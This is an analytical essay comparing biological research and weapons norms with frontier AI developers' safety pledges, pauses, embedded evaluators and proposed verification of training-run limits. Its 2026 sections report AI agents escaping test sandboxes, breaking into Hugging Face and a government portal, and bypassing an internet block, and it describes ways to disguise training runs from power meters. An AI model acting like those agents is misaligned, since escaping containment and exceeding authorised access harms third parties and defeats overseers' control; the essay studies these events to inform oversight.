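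The evidence that the ban affected governments is fairly good. They hide biological weapons programmes more carefully than nuclear ones, and at least one large country copied the treaty's central test into its criminal law. The evidence that the ban changed what biologists think of weapons work is weak. Thousands of American scientists were already petitioning against biological weapons in 1967, before the treaty, and thousands of Soviet scientists were making them in the 1980s, after it. The ban changed little about routine laboratory work except in the secret programmes, where it added another layer of deception.

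The best evidence that the lack of verification influenced research norms is from 2001, when John Bolton offered a code of conduct and national controls as part of a replacement for the protocol. His offer is good evidence about why codes reached the treaty's agenda, but only moderate evidence about why scientists wrote them. The organisers of the pledges in the 1980s had also cited the lack of verification, but they wanted inspectors as well, so they would presumably have kept circulating pledges even if they had got inspectors. Hardly any evidence connects the lack of verification with the review of experiments or DNA screening, and no evidence connects it with containment or mirror life.

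The lack of verification may have affected biologists most by sparing them work. Under the proposed protocol, staff at a declared vaccine plant would have filled in compulsory forms and occasionally shown foreign inspectors around. The scientists behind Project Jefferson might have had to explain to other governments why they wanted modified anthrax. Chemists at relevant factories have had similar duties since the 1990s. But a typical European country would have declared only tens of facilities, so most biologists would never have met an inspector.

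## The norms AI developers have tried, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, AI developers have signed statements of principle, held back a model, published safety policies and paused training, nearly always without a legal requirement to do so. Biologists' norms often gained force when a funder made them a condition of its grants. Funders have almost no such influence over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because these companies pay for their own research. Their norms have depended on the companies' willingness to follow them despite the drawbacks, and on outsiders noticing when a company stops.

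### Principles without a procedure

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants drew up 23 principles for AI, and hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed them. GeekWire reported that one principle was that human authorities should be able to audit how an AI system works. Another was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

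Soon afterwards, Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow, because they covered only why a system had caused harm and the explanation of judicial decisions made by AI. He wanted developers to be open about what their most advanced systems were for and how they worked.

Unlike the biologists' rules, the AI principles named no experiments to postpone and no one to check compliance, so a company could sign them without changing anything it did. In September 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 106,000 people have signed the call, but the companies building the technology can still ignore it.

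### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI took a more concrete step in February 2019, when it announced that it would release only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. The full model wrote coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it maliciously. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time until November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to weigh the risks and benefits of each size and to study them with outside partners.

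The decision started an argument much like the one over the bird flu papers. Critics complained that nobody could reproduce the results without the full model and the details of its training. Others compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had also made fakes easier without causing a disaster. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that researchers have to consider how others might misuse what they release.

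By August, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had reproduced the model OpenAI was withholding, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same. Some of these groups also released their versions in stages, so the norm spread a little. When OpenAI released the full model, it acknowledged that others had published larger ones since August. It completed the staged release partly to give later developers a full example to study.

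OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released by August. The fears may have been exaggerated, or the smaller models may have been too weak to be worth misusing. In either case, OpenAI lost only nine months and some goodwill, and the experiment showed how little time one developer can gain when others are close behind. OpenAI has since kept its flagship models private, but it also sells access to them, so it is hard to tell whether it does this out of caution or for commercial reasons.

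### Promises at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Each also promised to decide in advance which risks were too severe to accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce those risks.

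Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". He had good reason to say so. At a summit in Britain in 2023, four major developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the British testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

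Testers knew whether they had received a model, but the Seoul commitments are harder to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but only its staff can tell whether it follows one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the original 16 signatories had none that they recognised.

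### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took that to mean Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

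The pledge changed what Anthropic did. To comply, the company built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on these and other safeguards for its most capable models. It judged the cost reasonable but expected the next levels to be far more expensive, and it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, before reaching them.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

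- **Rivals.** If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.
- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a confident claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.
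- **Safeguards out of reach.** The security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible", according to a study by the research organisation RAND.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, and they had mostly not done so.

The second reason is a serious problem for any policy of this kind, because a threshold works only if the company can tell when it has crossed it. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

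They also point out that the pledge was always less firm than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They were unhappy with the rewrite at first but came to think it better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave in place one the company would not honour. That view is fair to Anthropic, but it is less reassuring to anyone deciding how far to trust the next promise, because the company withdrew this one when keeping it was about to require sacrifices.

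In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that it holds a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will match them. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless competitor, so Anthropic has not promised to wait in that situation.

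If every developer adopted the same two conditions and none had a clear lead, they could all be careful or all press on, each following the others. The outcome would depend partly on what they could learn about one another, and no independent body collects that evidence. The pledge to match careful competitors therefore has a verification gap, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with promises of a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert has to review a report only if it covers a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a report meets these conditions, so Williams and Freund worried that the company would be "grading its own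 homework".

Anthropic did not wait for that requirement to apply. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research, and expected the company to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. Anthropic also issued three more versions of the policy itself by the end of May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a fourth, dated 8 July. Rewriting its own rules five times in five months lets Anthropic correct mistakes quickly, but gives outsiders little time to hold it to any one version.

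### How the failures of 2026 came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. Agents are models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. These agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of August dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July.

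The public first heard of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring people that it supervised such tests constantly. If he is right, OpenAI had the evidence it needed but was not looking at it. No court has ruled on the claim.

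In another case, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August, before the Australian government did, and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days later. By comparison, the American policy of July 2026 gives biologists 24 hours to report an unexpected dangerous result.

OpenAI has also disclosed that its models reached the public internet during hacking tests run by outside organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would. Irregular, a security company, had meant to keep its test offline, which shows that outside testing can itself cause an incident.

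On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's spokesman had some grounds for telling CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

Bonta counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI. The figure is hard to interpret because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result. Outsiders can't correct for this without seeing the records. When a victim doesn't notice an intrusion, the public learns of it only if the company finds and discloses it.

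### Pauses that nobody had promised

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had extended the pause to all other training and testing of its most capable models, and to their use with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

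Reuters then reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions were a far greater sacrifice than signing a statement, because OpenAI gave up a release while its competitors kept releasing models. But OpenAI also chose when each pause began, what it covered and what would end it, and nobody outside the company could confirm that the work had stopped. The training pauses followed public embarrassment, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI would do about a problem that only its own staff knew about. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because the company acted on its own tests, before a release that might have caused harm.

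Anthropic said on 31 August that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, half a year after it dropped its pledge to pause. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the old policy had implied, which was to pause until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

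In July 2026 a staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier" brought the speed of AI development into public debate. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that developers admit independent evaluators, then coordinate their pace with one another, and finally cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it and to give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

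This was the first norm in the series to directly address the problem of checking. Evaluators quickly tried to define what it meant. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked companies to admit several evaluators and give them full control over what the evaluators write. They also asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and that their pay not depend on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the scheme "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

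A weaker promise followed on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The hard bargaining was over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. American negotiators had raised the same fear about biotechnology companies in 2001. The fear is reasonable here too, because training details may be valuable to a competitor, but they may also be essential for judging a model's risks.

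Anthropic was the first to settle an arrangement with independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may object publicly to these redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

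OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described arrangements with four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them in more detail.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, legal advice or the design of the models |
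| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one training run |
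| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Lasts six weeks; results on unreleased models stay private |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's scheme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standard for such work exists yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be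 enough* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to examine internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but OpenAI's first phase leaves them out. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the scheme as a way of meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the passage, in which OpenAI describes the accord as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls", a much easier standard to meet than employee-like access.

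Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the scheme a retreat. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, its remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Apollo did win the useful right to publish the conditions of its work, including questions it could not answer and cases where OpenAI refused to confirm something. This reduces the danger that a company will present a narrow review as evidence of overall safety. However, Apollo's pilot lasts only four months, and management at both companies chooses which evaluators get access. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four, because its work is largely a service to OpenAI's researchers.

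### Where the norms have become law

Several governments have made safety frameworks a legal duty. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call for frontier developers to write and publish a framework. But these rules leave much of the content to the developer. A company could remove a promise to pause from its framework and still comply, as long as it published the new version and followed it.

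The EU has the strongest powers to check AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Unlike METR or Apollo, the Commission does not need an invitation. But its powers mainly concern models on the European market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, so for at least another year American developers will largely decide how much an auditor sees.

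California is meanwhile trying to apply older laws to AI developers. On 16 November, the day OpenAI named its evaluators, Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. He accuses it of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. If the court accepts Bonta's argument, a developer that misrepresents its precautions could face penalties even if no law required them.

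## Which biological research norms could work for AI

Biologists' norms were strongest when a funder or supplier could refuse a scientist something she needed. Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so norms borrowed from biology need another source of pressure. The best candidate is the supply of specialised AI chips, which only a few companies can make.

### How the two fields differ

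| | Biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | In the United States, mostly the government for research on human pathogens | The companies themselves |
| How many actors | Thousands of laboratories, but few large DNA suppliers | About a dozen developers with safety frameworks, and very few chip makers |
| What outsiders can see | Little, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory | Large data centres and chip sales, but not what a model can do |
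| What restraint costs | Usually one project, or a delay | Possibly a company's place in the market or a country's military lead |
| What one violator can do | Release a pathogen, or sell DNA to a buyer whom others refused | Publish a dangerous model for anyone to copy, or push careful rivals to hurry |

A rule would be easier to negotiate in AI than in biology because it would have to cover a dozen companies rather than thousands of laboratories. Any company that didn't sign would also be easy to notice.

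Restraint required less sacrifice in biology than it would in AI. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought were poor, and Paul Berg and his colleagues put off a few experiments for some months. AI developers would have to hold back the product they sell.

One violator can do great harm in either field, but in AI a violator also makes restraint harder for everyone else. A virologist who declines to make a more contagious flu loses only a publication, while a developer that pauses may let a less careful rival take the lead. That risk was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause.

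### Codes of conduct

A code of conduct mainly helps people who have not noticed a danger, as many biologists in Rappert and Dando's seminars had not. Staff at frontier AI developers can hardly have missed the debate about AI risk, and their employers have already signed several sets of principles, so another code would add little.

The most useful part of the science academies' 2005 code is the duty to report violations. The AI counterpart would be a programme to protect employees who tell an outside body that their company has broken a rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider such programmes simple enough to start now. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

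An AI system could itself be designed to follow a code of conduct, which has no equivalent in biology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that AI systems be designed to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024, given a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Since then, AI agents at two leading companies have broken into other organisations' computers during tests, so it would be unwise to rely on a model's good conduct alone.

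### Review before funding

A government without grants to withhold would have to attach a review of AI projects to something else, such as a licence or access to chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would require an authority's approval before training.

The review should come before training as well as before release. When the American advisory board read the bird flu papers, the viruses already existed. A model can likewise do harm while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

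Reviewing AI research in advance is difficult because reviewers would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. A virologist can at least name the virus she plans to alter and the change she wants to make, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only by training it. Most proposals therefore use the size of the training run as a stand-in for danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that somebody still has to show that such a technical rule reduces the risk it targets.

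A rule that applies during training would help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of stopping a training run if the model's hacking ability reaches a set level in tests. American biologists already have a similar duty to stop at once if a virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous.

### Withheld publication

Holding back results has suited AI better than biology. The bird flu researchers had nothing to gain from leaving the methods out of their papers, whereas an AI company that keeps a model private can still sell access to it. A rival that has only a description of the model would also have to pay to train its own.

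Withholding a model gives only temporary protection, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, and that protection ends if one developer publishes a similar model for anyone to download. Withholding therefore helps most when people use the time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model can find.

### Supplier screening

Screening by suppliers is the closest match, because AI chips have an unusually narrow supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, but only two would require firms that rent out computing power to check their customers.

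A chip supplier learns less from an order than a DNA supplier, which can read the sequence its customer wants. A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, and the supplier can't tell from the sale which it will do. Sales records show who has the computing power, but someone other than the supplier has to check how buyers use it.

### Refusal in advance

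A group of biologists asked that nobody build mirror bacteria when doing so was still at least a decade away and few people had money or careers at stake. The closest AI counterpart is the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. It has far more signatures, but leading companies are already spending heavily on more capable models, and a ban would force them to abandon plans they care about.

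Developers can more easily refuse a narrow step that few of them need, as Evo 2's developers did when they left viruses that infect people out of its training data. The best time to refuse is before a business depends on the work.

Researchers who refuse to do certain work also have to define where that work begins. Chemists and biologists still disagree about whether building a mirror ribosome goes too far. For AI, a threshold of computing power would at least be measurable.

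### Opposing lessons from the Convention

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the Convention with agreements on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and exports, and concludes that verification is essential. Its main evidence from biology is that Biopreparat went undetected until defectors exposed it. The paper wrongly attributes the 2001 protocol to the expert group that finished its work in 1993, but this doesn't affect its conclusion.

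Their other cases are a better reason for caution. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after it had accepted inspections. But once Iran's programme was exposed, inspectors could go and look, which nobody had the right to do at Sverdlovsk. The inspectors found Iran in violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions.

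The history of nuclear verification supports Wasil and colleagues, with a qualification. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements, although undiscovered failures would not appear in this record. An earlier, weaker system repeatedly missed secret sites. He also found that every strong system grew out of a weaker one, so he recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that governments can strengthen quickly.

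Verification matters more for AI than it did for biological weapons. The UN's disarmament office and others value the Convention for the norm it set, even without inspectors. But that norm built on an older revulsion at germ weapons, and armies had little use for them. Millions of people like using AI, and governments expect military advantages from it. The Convention did not stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons, and an unverified ban on something its signatories badly want would probably do worse.

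Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, doubts that governments are ready to negotiate. He thinks they would first have to see the danger in the same way, agree that they must deal with it, and keep the number of negotiating countries small. In August 2026 he judged China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. He also warned that China might join talks to slow the United States, because in earlier arms talks China had proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Negotiating a limit on training runs would encourage the same tactic, since each country would prefer a limit just above its own largest run.

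The Convention's history supports Lewis's claim about the number of countries. The United States and the Soviet bloc settled the main text between them in 1971, while the 189 current members have spent four years on one report. The history gives less support to his claim about a shared sense of danger, because the United States signed while thinking the weapons nearly useless, and the Soviet Union signed when it was about to expand its programme. Lewis's conditions are therefore more convincing as requirements for an effective treaty than as requirements for getting governments to sign one.

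Those conditions could also change quickly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, might bring rivals together as the Cuban missile crisis did. Governments would then need verification methods that someone had already built and tested.

### When states agree to limit a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that how hard a technology is to control by treaty depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, but when the technology is widely used, each visit may reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty, so governments let inspectors see less.

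They applied these questions to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. A simplified version of their results, with examples, looks like this:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

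Rockets show how a technology can change category as its military and civilian versions become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, American analysts struggled to distinguish Soviet missiles from space rockets because both used similar launch pads. The Soviet Union then began putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known sites. By the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States no longer insisted on inspections.

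Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right box a "dead zone". It includes anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers tried and failed to ban three times, partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Convention is the only agreement they found there, and they consider it flawed because nobody can verify it properly. They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and governments won't want to show that code to rivals when so much else depends on it.

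This is a strong argument against banning military AI, but a weaker one against limiting large training runs, because an inspector enforcing a size limit needs to know only how much computing went into a model, not what the model is for. But the limit would also restrict peaceful work, so developers and governments would resist it more strongly than a ban on weapons. Secrecy would also remain a problem, because the same data centre may hold a company's most valuable models and a government's private data.

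Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate what others do with AI than to limit who has it, because governments can see the effects of an attack without inspecting any code. But as the two acknowledge, governments can then respond only after the damage, which is a poor plan for a harm as large as a pandemic.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

A weapons laboratory can fit inside a vaccine institute, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat.

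Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size by its number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In a test they cite, a program for finding data centres recognised every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

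These results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unexplained. That is still a lot of chips, but investigators would know roughly how many they were looking for, which is not possible with anthrax bacteria.

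Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips more than buildings. They add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres, so a search for a single huge building could miss it.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a known building are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a simple meter on the electricity supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. The power drawn by chips answering users' questions has no such steady rhythm.

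In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator wasn't hiding anything, with false alarms 1% of the time. Of eight ways tested to disguise the rhythm, the most effective was varying the work in each step by extreme amounts, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model with this disguise.

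The results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, not measurements from a real data centre. The meter also identifies training only by a rhythm in the power data, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off.

Checking the computers more closely would take equipment that hardly exists yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement:

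- security features inside the chips;
- devices that read the traffic between chips;
- sensors such as power meters;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

The last three could begin soon. People will probably be able to cheat the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Biology has no equivalent of those three, so AI has better prospects, even though much of the work remains.

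### How fast a size limit goes out of date

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so experts are far from agreeing on a number.

Any number would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then two years later it needs

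10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and if efficiency improves sixfold a year, it needs

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and Scher and Thiergart both cite. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also checked its estimates by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less computing. That check gave yearly savings of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

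Other evidence suggests that a single yearly rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains to two changes: a new model design called the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depended on scale. Ho and colleagues' rate amounts to a 22,000-fold improvement in ten years, but for very small training runs the improvement could be only 20-fold. A regulator might therefore see little change for several years and then a sudden jump.

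The rates above may also be too low, because they mostly describe the main stage of training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after that stage add another threefold a year. Combined with the threefold rate above, that would be ninefold a year, which would reduce the 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in two years.

The effect on detection is easiest to see in days. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a rough figure for an H100:

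| Training needed for the same ability | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, today | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years at threefold | 32 days | 322 days |
| 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after two years at sixfold | 8 days | 80 days |

Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips. Such a site is no threat at first because the run would take almost eight years. Two years later, the same site could finish the run in under a year, or in less than three months at the faster rate. Newer chips would shorten these times further.

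If a regulator leaves the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, developers will soon be able to train a model with the dangerous ability with less compute. If she lowers the limit, she has to find smaller sites and supervise more companies. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before other kinds of enforcement. The Convention's ban is based on purpose, which avoids this problem but is much harder to verify. A limit on training runs could help for several years, but would need regular revision and would not work indefinitely.

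### A pledge that outsiders could check

The leading AI developers could promise not to start any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP without outside review. Baker gives a similar example, in which an independent auditor must approve certain high-risk runs in advance. The developers' pledge would need rules for who reports, who checks and what counts as one run.

Each developer would tell a national authority how many AI chips it owns or rents, where they are, and which training runs it plans above a tenth of the compute limit. Further training of an existing model would count towards that model's total, so that developers couldn't evade the rules by splitting one large run into several small ones. Chip makers and firms that rent out computing power would separately report who their customers are. The authority could then compare the two sets of reports, much as UN inspectors checked Iraq's account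 against its suppliers' records.

Independent evaluators would review the plan, the safeguards and the tests scheduled during training. They would need the power to refuse approval, and their pay could not depend on their decision. A separate team of inspectors would count chips, install power meters and audit the records. If the pledge became an international agreement, the inspectors would have to include people the other governments trusted.

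**How a breach would come to light.** The answer depends on how the developer cheats:

| Breach | What could reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting before the review ends | A power meter, or an employee | Smaller permitted runs also set off the meter |
| Reporting a run as smaller than it was | Computing time that nobody can account for, or repeating part of the run | Repeating it safely needs a computer centre that both sides trust |
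| Spreading a run over several sites | Adding up the records of all the sites | One missing site spoils the total |
| Training at a secret site | Chip sales, satellites, whistleblowers | Small sites leave few traces |

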